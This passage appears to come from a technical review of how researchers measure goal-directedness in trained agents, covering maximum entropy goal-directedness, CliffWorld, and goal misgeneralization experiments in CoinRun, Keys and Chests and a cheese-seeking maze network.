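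The capability failure resembles the random path in the earlier experiment. Its script moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorised route. Under a model that treats every move as equally likely, 50 random moves would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, and the device score of 69 is essentially no better.

The goal misgeneralization result is much more decisive, but its trajectories came from a script that computes shortest paths. The calculation shows that the method can detect a planner with the wrong goal. For their trained networks, Langosco and colleagues proposed a likely goal and checked whether the behaviour matched it, without running the calculation.

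A richer set of devices would also have changed the odds. One such device is a table with one action for each square of the grid, filled in by watching the policy in training. The misgeneralizing script heads for the same square as before, so the table would predict its path about as well as the planner does. The experiment didn't include such a table, so the odds of 8 million to 1 are evidence only against devices that react just to the cell in front of them.

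### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the planner with random action instead of the list of devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, which here serves as the reward function.

The planner in MEG comes from the maximal causal entropy model. For every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. In an environment where the agent can observe the full state, these policies form a single family indexed by the rationality parameter β. A large positive β gives nearly optimal behaviour, zero gives random behaviour, and a large negative β gives behaviour that minimises utility. The score of a policy π for a utility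 function *U* is

MEG(π, *U*) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π_β is the member of the family with parameter β, *n* is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and E averages over what π actually does. Because the observer picks the best β, a clumsy agent can still get a positive score. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, since halving β then gives the same predictions.

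MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability, then moves left or right. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A random guess about its move has an expected log-probability of ln(1/2), or −0.69. The best-fitting planner has β = ln 2 and predicts the correct direction with probability 0.8, so its expected log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

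The scores can be read as evidence. Over 20 independent choices, the 80% mouse's scores add up to about 3.9 units, which corresponds to odds of roughly 47 to 1 in favor of the cheese planner over random movement.

To find the best β, the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with some value of β and compute π_β by working backwards from the end of the episode.
2. Subtract the expected utility of π_β from that of the observed policy.
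3. Raise β if the difference is positive, lower it if the difference is negative, and return to the first step until the difference is zero.

The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while random movement has 0. Starting from β = 0, the algorithm therefore raises β until the planner's expected utility is also 0.6, which happens at β = ln 2. There is only one peak, so the search can't settle on the wrong value.

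If the observer has no particular goal in mind, a second algorithm adjusts the utility function as well as β. The utility function can be a small neural network that assigns a number to each state. This search can get stuck at a poor solution, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its action would take it. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and any other square −1.

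One experiment added random actions to an optimal policy. At a random-action rate of 0.1, the policy scored 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the second algorithm found. At a rate of 0.5, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were close to zero.

The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that usually takes the best action, probably because MEG assumes a different kind of noise. Its planner makes mistakes less often when they would lose more utility, whereas these policies slip just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. The algorithm has to lower β to match their poor returns, and the planner then predicts nearly random movement everywhere. A utility function with a milder penalty for the cliff would fit the same behaviour better. An observer who reported only the first score would conclude that the policy was hardly goal-directed.

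The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward roughly halved, though it rose a little between three squares and four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence of optimisation. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares, so it looks like a policy that optimises for those squares alone. With a one-square goal, the search found a lower score than the true reward's, which illustrates why its results are lower bounds.

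### Xu and Rivera's ratio

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) avoid choosing a goal. They draw many random reward functions and compute an optimal policy for each. Their measure is how often a given policy turns up this way, divided by how often it turns up when actions are picked at random. Since nobody can enumerate all reward functions, they estimate the ratio by training a classifier to predict whether a policy came from the optimised set or the random set. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for the optimised set, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Another version compares policies optimised for sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with policies optimised for rewards spread over many states.

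In environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifier was whether the policy ever chose to stay where it was. Optimal policies stayed put less often than random ones. Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a simulated driving game, and trained new classifiers on policies that had learned from random reward functions. Policies that used tree search received ratings about as high as policies that looked up the best action in a learned table, so the measure did not distinguish planning from looking up stored actions.

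In a further test in Taxi, Xu and Rivera took trained policies and, in about half of the states where the policy stayed put, substituted an action that moved away. The classifier rated the altered policies higher than the originals. This suggests that it had learned to recognise movement, and Xu and Rivera describe the tests as inconclusive.

They also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, training on the error from either every token (a word or part of a word) or a few random tokens. A classifier that read the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds of training, even on a second set of problems. This result comes from a large network, but it shows only that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, not that either kind of copy has a goal or a planner.

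### What a high score leaves open

MEG measures the evidence that a policy pursues a goal rather than acting at random, and very few trained policies act at random. On the training layout of the two-row grid, the rightward heuristic makes six moves, each the single best move towards the right end. A planner with a very large β predicts all six with near certainty, so the heuristic scores 6 × ln 4, or 8.3, the maximum for six decisions with four actions each. A policy that searched for a route would score the same.

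A high score is more informative when the situations are more varied, because changing the environment can expose the heuristic. With the wall in place, the heuristic never reaches the right end, and its score for that goal over a 20-move episode falls almost to zero, because random movement would very rarely get there either. Similarly, if the mouse always goes left, it scores the full 0.69 for the cheese when the cheese is always on the left, but zero when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

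MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes a policy only in the situations where it was measured. They add that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves differ and they therefore spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest measuring behaviour under deliberate changes to the environment, but leave this to future work.

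The observer must also choose which variables a utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, by the same construction that produces the degenerate planner-reward pairs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. If the observer leaves out the variable the policy is steering, the score may be misleadingly low.

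Even well-chosen variables may not identify the final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. When the coin never moves, an agent's actions affect whether it gets the coin only through its position, so it scores at least as high for some goal about its position as for the coin.

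A policy that perfectly minimises a utility function scores as high as one that perfectly maximises it, so the mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same 0.69 as the mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a simple correction would make the score negative for policies that do worse than random, but they use the uncorrected version.

The other obstacle is computation. The exact version of the algorithm computes a value for every action in every state and repeats this for each new β. This is feasible in CliffWorld, which has 40 squares, but a game that shows the agent colour images has far too many states to enumerate. MacDermott and colleagues say that approximations might help, though they would make the bound less certain. Langosco and colleagues report the same difficulty with agents and devices, and add that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over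 objectives.

Measures from 2025 and 2026 can be applied to larger networks mostly because they use small environments, which avoids having to model a complicated world. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses block-stacking tasks and adjusts the score for the model's capabilities, while *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves on a grid with an optimal policy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, defines an "intention quotient" between 0 and 1 that measures how close a policy comes to achieving or avoiding a goal. In such comparisons, a heuristic that happens to take the best actions scores as high as a planner.

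Two 2025 papers also cast doubt on the whole approach. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because an observer can usually interpret a system as an agent in many ways. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that goal-directedness has no objective measure. There is still a definite answer to the narrower question of whether one stated set of planners predicts this policy better on these levels than one stated set of heuristics.

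### Building the missing rival

For a trained network, the natural rival to a planner is a learned heuristic, meaning a heuristic policy that someone has fitted to the network's own behaviour. Orseau and colleagues allow for this in principle, since they note that the devices could be decision trees or neural networks. Xu and Rivera recognise that random policies are a very poor baseline for highly coherent ones, but the replacements they suggest are policies derived from other reward functions or trajectories. A comparison with learned heuristics could go as follows:

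1. Record the network's observations and actions on many training levels.
2. Fit a family of heuristics to the record, such as shallow decision trees or small networks whose only input is the area around the agent. They receive no reward function and no simulator.
3. Fit a family of planners to the same record, by choosing a goal, a noise level and a search budget.
4. Freeze both families and compare the probabilities they assign to the network's actions on new kinds of level.

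Step 4 prevents either side from repairing its description after seeing the result. It also makes the comparison depend less on priors, because a family that has only memorised the training record will predict badly on the new levels.

Suppose a planner model aiming for the right end of the grid gives a uniquely best action a probability of 0.97 and each other action 0.01, while a fitted heuristic gives "right" 0.97 everywhere. On the training layout they make identical predictions, so the odds between them remain even however many episodes are observed. Both would predict the network's actions much better than a model of random action. With the wall in column 7, the planner model gives a step down from column 6 a probability of 0.97. If the network pushes right instead, each push favours the heuristic by 97 to 1, and three pushes together favour it by about 900,000 to 1.

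These odds would count too heavily against a committed planner, for which the three pushes could be a single mistake. The planner family should therefore include planners with search limits and commitment, just as the agents in the balloon world needed the option of switching goals.

The heuristic family needs limits too. A large enough network can imitate a planner on every level in the record, and may even learn to search. If such a network then predicts the new levels well, the observer has learned nothing about whether the original policy plans. One remedy is to start with very simple heuristics and report how complex they must become to match the planner. The planner description adds little if a three-branch decision tree does as well, but there is some evidence for it if the heuristics keep failing on unfamiliar mazes while a planner with one fixed goal continues to predict well.

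Heuristics take less computation to fit than planners, because fitting them is ordinary supervised learning, while a planner requires a search through the environment for each candidate goal. Mazes are therefore a good place to begin, since a computer can quickly find exact shortest routes in them. The mazes should contain dead ends, so that a heuristic like the sidestep rule can't be mistaken for a planner.

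## Testing a trained game agent away from its training levels

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known tests of trained agents on unfamiliar kinds of level, using modified versions of several Procgen games. In each game, they trained an agent on levels where pursuing a proxy also achieved the intended goal, then tested it on levels where pursuing the proxy did not. The results show where each agent went, but Langosco and colleagues leave open whether the agent used a planner to get there.

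The agents were feedforward networks, which compute each move from the current image alone and keep no memory between moves, so they can't store a plan and follow it. If they plan at all, they have to plan again at every step. A model that treats them as committing to plans can therefore at most summarise their behaviour.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level seen from the side and has to get past enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Touching it ended the episode and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels, then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

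An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would touch an invisible coin. The agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had some influence on its route.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory. They averaged results over ten training runs with different random choices, such as the network's starting weights, and tested on 1,000 episodes. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. The failure therefore doesn't depend on PPO or on the lack of memory.

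Slightly varying the coin's position during training largely prevents this failure. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, and found that doing so in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every training level, and their agents went for coins anywhere.

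*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about whether so few levels are enough. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does clearly worse than the best possible on the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 2% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues only the proxy then loses at most 0.02 of its average return, so training that may stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best return could stop at that agent. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it, and in CoinRun 2% was mostly enough for the agent to learn to pursue the coin. Still, an observer can't assume that an agent pursues the coin just because the coin sometimes moved in training.

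Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of optimal performance. In their gridworlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust to goal misgeneralization than ordinary training, but did not always prevent it.

### The actor and the critic point to different goals

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's actor and critic separately. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed how sensitive the estimates were to each pixel, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

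Then they made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and was lower once the agent had passed it. An actor that sought the states its critic rated highest would therefore stop at the wall or come back after passing through. This actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate at which it does this is very probably above 97%.

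If the agent were a planner with a single reward function, the critic's estimate would be the return that the actor's moves go on to earn under that function. Two candidates come close:

- *A reward for being at the wall* fits the critic. But an agent that plans for this reward would stay at the wall, and the actor leaves.
- *A reward for moving right* fits the actor. But there is still room to move right beyond the wall, so the critic's estimate should not peak there.

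A reward given only on first contact with the wall should make the estimate peak just before the wall and fall after it, but it doesn't explain why the actor carried on to the right every time. Under this reward, every move beyond the wall is equally worthless, so the actor would have no reason to keep going right rather than turn round or stand still.

One reply is that the finished agent doesn't use its critic. A reward for moving right still describes the actor alone, and that description passed the permeable wall test, which could have shown that the actor was heading for the wall instead.

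This is a fair defence, but it leaves a claim with little content. A reward for each step to the right, combined with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, is almost the degenerate greedy pair, which rewards the agent for whatever it does. The description has more content only if the agent will sometimes go left now to get further right later. The disagreement also shows the risk of inferring an agent's goal from its value estimates, since anyone who did so here would have wrongly predicted that the agent stops at the wall.

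Some disagreement between the actor and the critic is expected, because they have different jobs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to distinguish situations where it should accept a part from those where it should reject one. The critic has to predict future reward, which also depends on how many parts are left.

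They then measured what the actor and critic learn in Procgen when each has its own network. The actor's features carried 96% less information about which situation follows which than they did in a shared network, while the critic's carried 324% more. These figures don't transfer directly to the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic shared most of their layers, but they suggest that if either part models the future, it is more likely to be the critic.

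### A planner for the right end or a heuristic

Several descriptions of the CoinRun actor still fit its behavior after the coin is moved and the wall is opened. The hypothetical heuristic in this table presses right, jumps when an obstacle or enemy is close, and makes no comparisons.

| Change to the level | Planner for the end wall | Planner for the farthest point to the right | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
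| Coin moved to the middle | Ignores the coin | Ignores the coin | Ignores the coin |
| Permeable end wall | Stops at the wall | Goes through | Goes through |
| Only route starts with steps to the left | Takes the route | Takes the route | Gets stuck |
| Lower tunnel blocked at the far end, upper tunnel open | Takes the upper tunnel | Takes the upper tunnel | Enters whichever tunnel is straight ahead |

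Langosco and colleagues ran the tests in the first two rows. The results count against a planner that aims for the end wall, but a planner that aims for the farthest point would produce the same moves as the heuristic in both tests. Only a test with a detour would distinguish these two, and neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report one.

The length of the detour matters too. A planner that searches only a few steps ahead might fail when the detour takes ten steps to the left but succeed when it takes two. An agent that fails even at two steps is probably not searching at all.

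Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) inadvertently showed in *CoinRun* that ordinary CoinRun levels demand little foresight. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. They also wrote a script that takes no input from the game and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

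With so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is more than eleven standard errors, so it isn't sampling noise. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it survived to pass more coins. A better baseline for coin-seeking is the same network with the coin invisible, because the agent is then equally good at surviving in both conditions. They note that their scores differ considerably from the original ones because the original experiment used a different baseline.

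Their own method, ACE, provides an upper reference point. It generates candidate reward functions and then trains the agent on one of them. After a human chose the candidate that corresponded to the coin, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent's score is about a fifth of the way from the blind script's score to that of this coin-seeking agent. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it works, but the comparison uses only its score.

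Armstrong and colleagues also show two levels in which the standard agent got stuck. In one, it reached the right wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent. This resembles the rightward heuristic pushing against its wall on the two-row grid, but an agent that planned to get as far right as possible would also stay there. The level is strong evidence that the standard agent wasn't planning to reach the coin, particularly as the ACE agent went back for the coin in the same situation, but it doesn't show whether the standard agent plans.

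In the other level, which is more informative, the agent stayed to the left of some monsters and never went past them. Dying in CoinRun only forfeits the chance of a later reward, and waiting for the 1,000-step time limit earns nothing, so a competent planner trying to reach the right end should eventually risk going past the monsters. A learned reaction such as "don't step towards a nearby monster" would lead directly to the endless wait. A planner with a very short search might also wait, if waiting one more step always looked slightly safer than moving. The level favours the learned reaction only slightly, because it is a single illustration with no count of how often the agent behaved this way.

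On this evidence, it is safer to describe the CoinRun agent as a heuristic that moves right and avoids hazards than as a planner that tries to reach the farthest point. Both descriptions predict the same observed behavior, but the heuristic accounts for the monsters more easily and doesn't imply detours that nobody has seen the agent make.

### Keys that are no longer useful

In the game Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return.

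"It is trying to collect keys" describes the agent's behavior well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that picking up keys may be easier to learn than opening chests, because in the training mazes it happens more often and reliably leads to reward.

But the agent had another habit that does not fit a key-collecting planner. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent was drawn to this display and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in it, leaving chests unopened. A planner that knew how the game worked would gain nothing by this, because it already has those keys and the display is outside the maze. To keep describing the agent as a planner, an observer must add a false belief that the display is part of the maze, whereas a heuristic of steering towards anything that looks like a key explains the habit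 without that extra assumption.

Shah and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in a gridworld where apples earn reward, monsters take it away, and a shield destroys a monster on contact. They trained agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. Later in the long episodes, the agents had often destroyed every monster, but they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They took somewhat more shields and somewhat fewer apples than agents trained on the long episodes.

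The agents' behaviour fits a mixture of pursuing shields and pursuing apples, so it would be wrong to say that they pursue only one. The proportions have to be measured. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

### The yellow gem, the red line and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape when choosing between goals. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in a maze that contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to get there. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points. In another of their experiments, an agent kept going to the corner of a maze after the cheese had moved,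 which led other researchers to study that network's internals.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports problems with the original test that weaken the conclusion that the agent's goal was "the yellow thing". The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many trials, then, the agent could not have rejected the red line, because the line was missing from the image it received.

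They built a simpler version with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, pure colours and objects that stay visible. A training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In the main experiments, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on 1,000 new levels. They also measured accidental contact by pairing the yellow line with an invisible object. The agents stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the line, so a score of 80% indicates a full preference.

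With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others trained the same way preferred the gem. Most agents remained just as good at getting through the maze.

The explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone, and training rewards both equally. An agent that relies on red can detect the yellow gem but not the green line. One that relies on green can detect both, and the line also has the shape familiar from training. The apparent preference for shape in some agents and for colour in others may therefore depend only on which grid each agent happened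 to learn to use.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this on black backgrounds by making agents choose between a red line and a green one, and the agents split roughly evenly. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so the choice of grid explains much of that variation but not all of it. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible only in the red grid, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

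Some preferences are very rare among agents trained the same way. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable. A researcher who had trained only that agent and tested it thoroughly would have described its behavior correctly but misjudged what the training procedure usually produces.

These results don't establish whether the agents plan their routes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed dead ends from the mazes so that an agent would not have to cross one object to reach the other, but this also removed the levels that best distinguish a planner from an agent using a heuristic. Even when both objects were invisible, some agents found the exit condition faster than random movement would, taking 38 steps on average instead of 96. These agents evidently had some way of covering a maze that didn't depend on seeing a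 goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that an agent in the original game might learn a rule, such as following the left wall, for the levels where the line has vanished.

### Predicting choices from training history

The largest recent follow-up, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tests hundreds of choices between objects instead of the single choice between gem and line. Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed shape and colour. Twelve agents learned one goal, and another 96 learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then put every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The pairs included shapes and a colour that had never appeared in training.

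To test whether these choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and applied the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, using the scores as values. If *A* scores 1 more than *B*, and *B* scores 1 more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* 73% of the time and *A* over *C* 88% of the time. The model can fail, because no set of scores would fit an agent that chose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right 89.73% of the time.

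The scores are good support for a claim that predicts which object an agent reaches, but not for a claim about how it gets there. They would fit just as well if each network had learned to move towards certain shapes and colours and could not compare routes. The mazes were also fairly open, since each square had a one in five chance of being a wall.

Shape influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, which reverses the original result with the gem and the line. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, since image networks of this kind are known to favour shape. Together with the findings about colour grids, this result suggests that neither preference holds for trained agents in general.

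After learning a second goal, agents still favoured features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned less about the second goal's new features. An observer who knows only the latest reward function may therefore miss part of what an agent pursues.

Brown and Young then predicted the agents' preferences from training history alone, using a model with 57 parameters shared by all the agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. They trained each agent with only one seed, so the broad patterns are more reliable than any single agent's scores.

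### How to run such a test

These experiments suggest a procedure for anyone who has a trained game agent and a proposed description of its goal.

1. *List what never varied in training.* In the games above, this included the coin's position, the wall beside it, the colour of the line, the ratio of keys to chests and the length of an episode. Each constant is a possible proxy.
2. *Vary one constant at a time, then several together.* Moving the coin separated it from the right end, but separating the end wall from "further right" took a permeable wall.
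3. *Add detours of different lengths.* Some should begin by leading away from the supposed goal, and some levels should have dead ends. Without these, the test can identify a destination but not a planner.
4. *Look at the levels at the network's own resolution.* An agent can't choose an object that has vanished from its image.
5. *Check that the agent is still competent.* When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it simply got stuck, which revealed nothing about its goal. Deaths, timeouts and episode lengths show whether this has happened.

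The main baseline should be the same network on the same levels with the object made invisible, which measures how often the agent touches the object by accident. A script that acts without observing the game shows how hard the levels are, and an agent trained on the varied levels shows what score is realistic for an agent that does pursue the intended goal.

The number of training seeds needed depends on what the description is about. If it concerns one particular network, such as one about to be deployed, other seeds are irrelevant and the effort should go into testing more levels. A preference near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points after 100 levels and 3 points after 1,000.

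If the description is of a training procedure, each seed counts as one observation, however many levels the agent plays. Ten seeds will very probably include at least one example of a preference that arises in a quarter of runs. A 95% chance of seeing a preference at least once requires 29 seeds if it arises in one run in ten, and about 1,500 if it arises in one run in 500.

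## Finding what drives a maze agent's choice between two destinations

After Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, their maze agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what determines this choice by studying the agent's behaviour and activations.

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. It receives a picture of the whole maze at each step and has no memory. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right, and the agent learned to reach it in nearly every episode. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere.

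### Which distances predict the choice

The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. The agent starts at the bottom left, and in many mazes its routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then split at a fork. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had such a fork and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

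They then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Of the 11 features they tried, three had a stable effect across many versions of the regression: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. A larger value of any of them made the agent less likely to reach the cheese.

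| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. In one maze from the team's earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the mouse detoured four squares on its way to the corner to get cheese near the corner. In another maze, it would not detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner.

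The effects of the two distances from the fork to the cheese, the number of steps and the straight-line distance, are hard to separate because the distances have a correlation of 0.886 and dropping either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. Two members of the team examined them further in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (Grietzer and Turner, 2023). They are confident that the number of steps matters, because lengthening a route by hand without changing any straight-line distance reliably made the agent less likely to set off for the cheese. They consider the evidence for the straight-line effect weak, because dropping that feature did not lower accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs and their few hand-edited mazes gave mixed results.

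Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks, each trained with the cheese confined to a region of a different size. The coefficient for steps was negative in every network. The coefficient for straight-line distance from fork to cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

### Why a planner with a map should ignore straight lines

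Suppose the agent plans with a complete map, and its reward function gives one fixed reward for reaching the cheese and another for reaching the corner. At a fork with the cheese *c* steps away and the corner *k* steps away, it compares

γ^*c* · *R*(cheese) with γ^*k* · *R*(corner)

where γ is the discount factor. Only the step counts appear. Cheese at the end of a straight ten-step corridor should attract this planner exactly as much as cheese that is ten steps away around a bend but only two squares away through a wall. If the agent goes for the second piece more often, the formula is wrong.

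The formula also doesn't include the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, which is the strongest predictor. That distance can't simply be a proxy for *k*, because a more distant corner should make the cheese more attractive, but the observed effect has the opposite sign. This is better evidence against the planner than the disputed straight-line effect.

One of the discarded features is some evidence for a planner. Because the mazes have no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner must pass through the fork, so its length is *c* + *k*. When Grietzer and Turner added this length to the three stable features, its coefficient was positive and accuracy rose 1.7 points to 84.1%, a larger gain than from the straight-line distance between fork and cheese. They set the result aside because the coefficient is negative when the length is the only feature. But if *c* is held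 fixed, the length can grow only through *k*, so a planner weighing two routes would produce a positive coefficient. The evidence is still weak, because the features are closely correlated and almost any fourth feature improved accuracy.

### A bounded planner as a reply

A planner can be sensitive to straight-line distance if it can't search the whole maze. A-star search often uses straight-line distance to estimate how far each square is from the goal. If the search stops before it reaches the cheese, its estimate of the total path length still includes that guess, so cheese that is close in a straight line seems fewer steps away than it is. Both the number of steps and the straight-line distance would then affect the planner's choice, as they seem to affect the agent's.

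Two kinds of maze would distinguish this bounded planner from an agent that is simply drawn to cheese near it in the image.

- *Short routes.* In one maze, the cheese is six steps along a straight corridor. In another, it is six steps away around a U-shaped bend, which puts it two squares from the fork. A search that covers six steps finds the true length of both routes, so the planner should treat them alike. An agent drawn by closeness should prefer the cheese around the bend.
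- *Dead ends beside the cheese.* A dead end that runs up to the far side of the cheese's wall should trap a planner whose search is shorter than the dead end, because every step into it lowers the guess. Since it has to plan afresh at each step, the agent would stay there. If closeness affects only which destination the agent heads for, and it finds routes in some other way, it should avoid the dead end.

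Mini and colleagues ran neither comparison. Their observations about dead ends, and those of others, count against a very short search. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a student project on the same network, the agent very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze. A long search would also avoid dead ends, but it would reach most nearby cheese, so the straight-line guess would have little influence.

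A planner-based model could still fit if the agent picks a destination using rough distances and then searches for the route properly. The straight-line distance from the fork to the corner should then also affect its choice. On its own, that distance predicted the choice no better than always guessing "cheese". When combined with other features, its coefficient had the sign that such a planner would produce, so the regressions don't settle whether the agent plans this way.

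### Channels that track the cheese

The network has 32,768 activations about halfway through, arranged as 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that covers the whole image. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven whose high values moved when they moved the cheese.

To check whether these eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, they ran the network on a second maze, copied the channels' values into its computation for the first maze, and let it finish. If the channels carry nothing else, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Over 200 mazes, doing so changed the preferred action at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the second maze had the cheese elsewhere. So the channels carry mainly the cheese's location, along with some other information that affects the choice.

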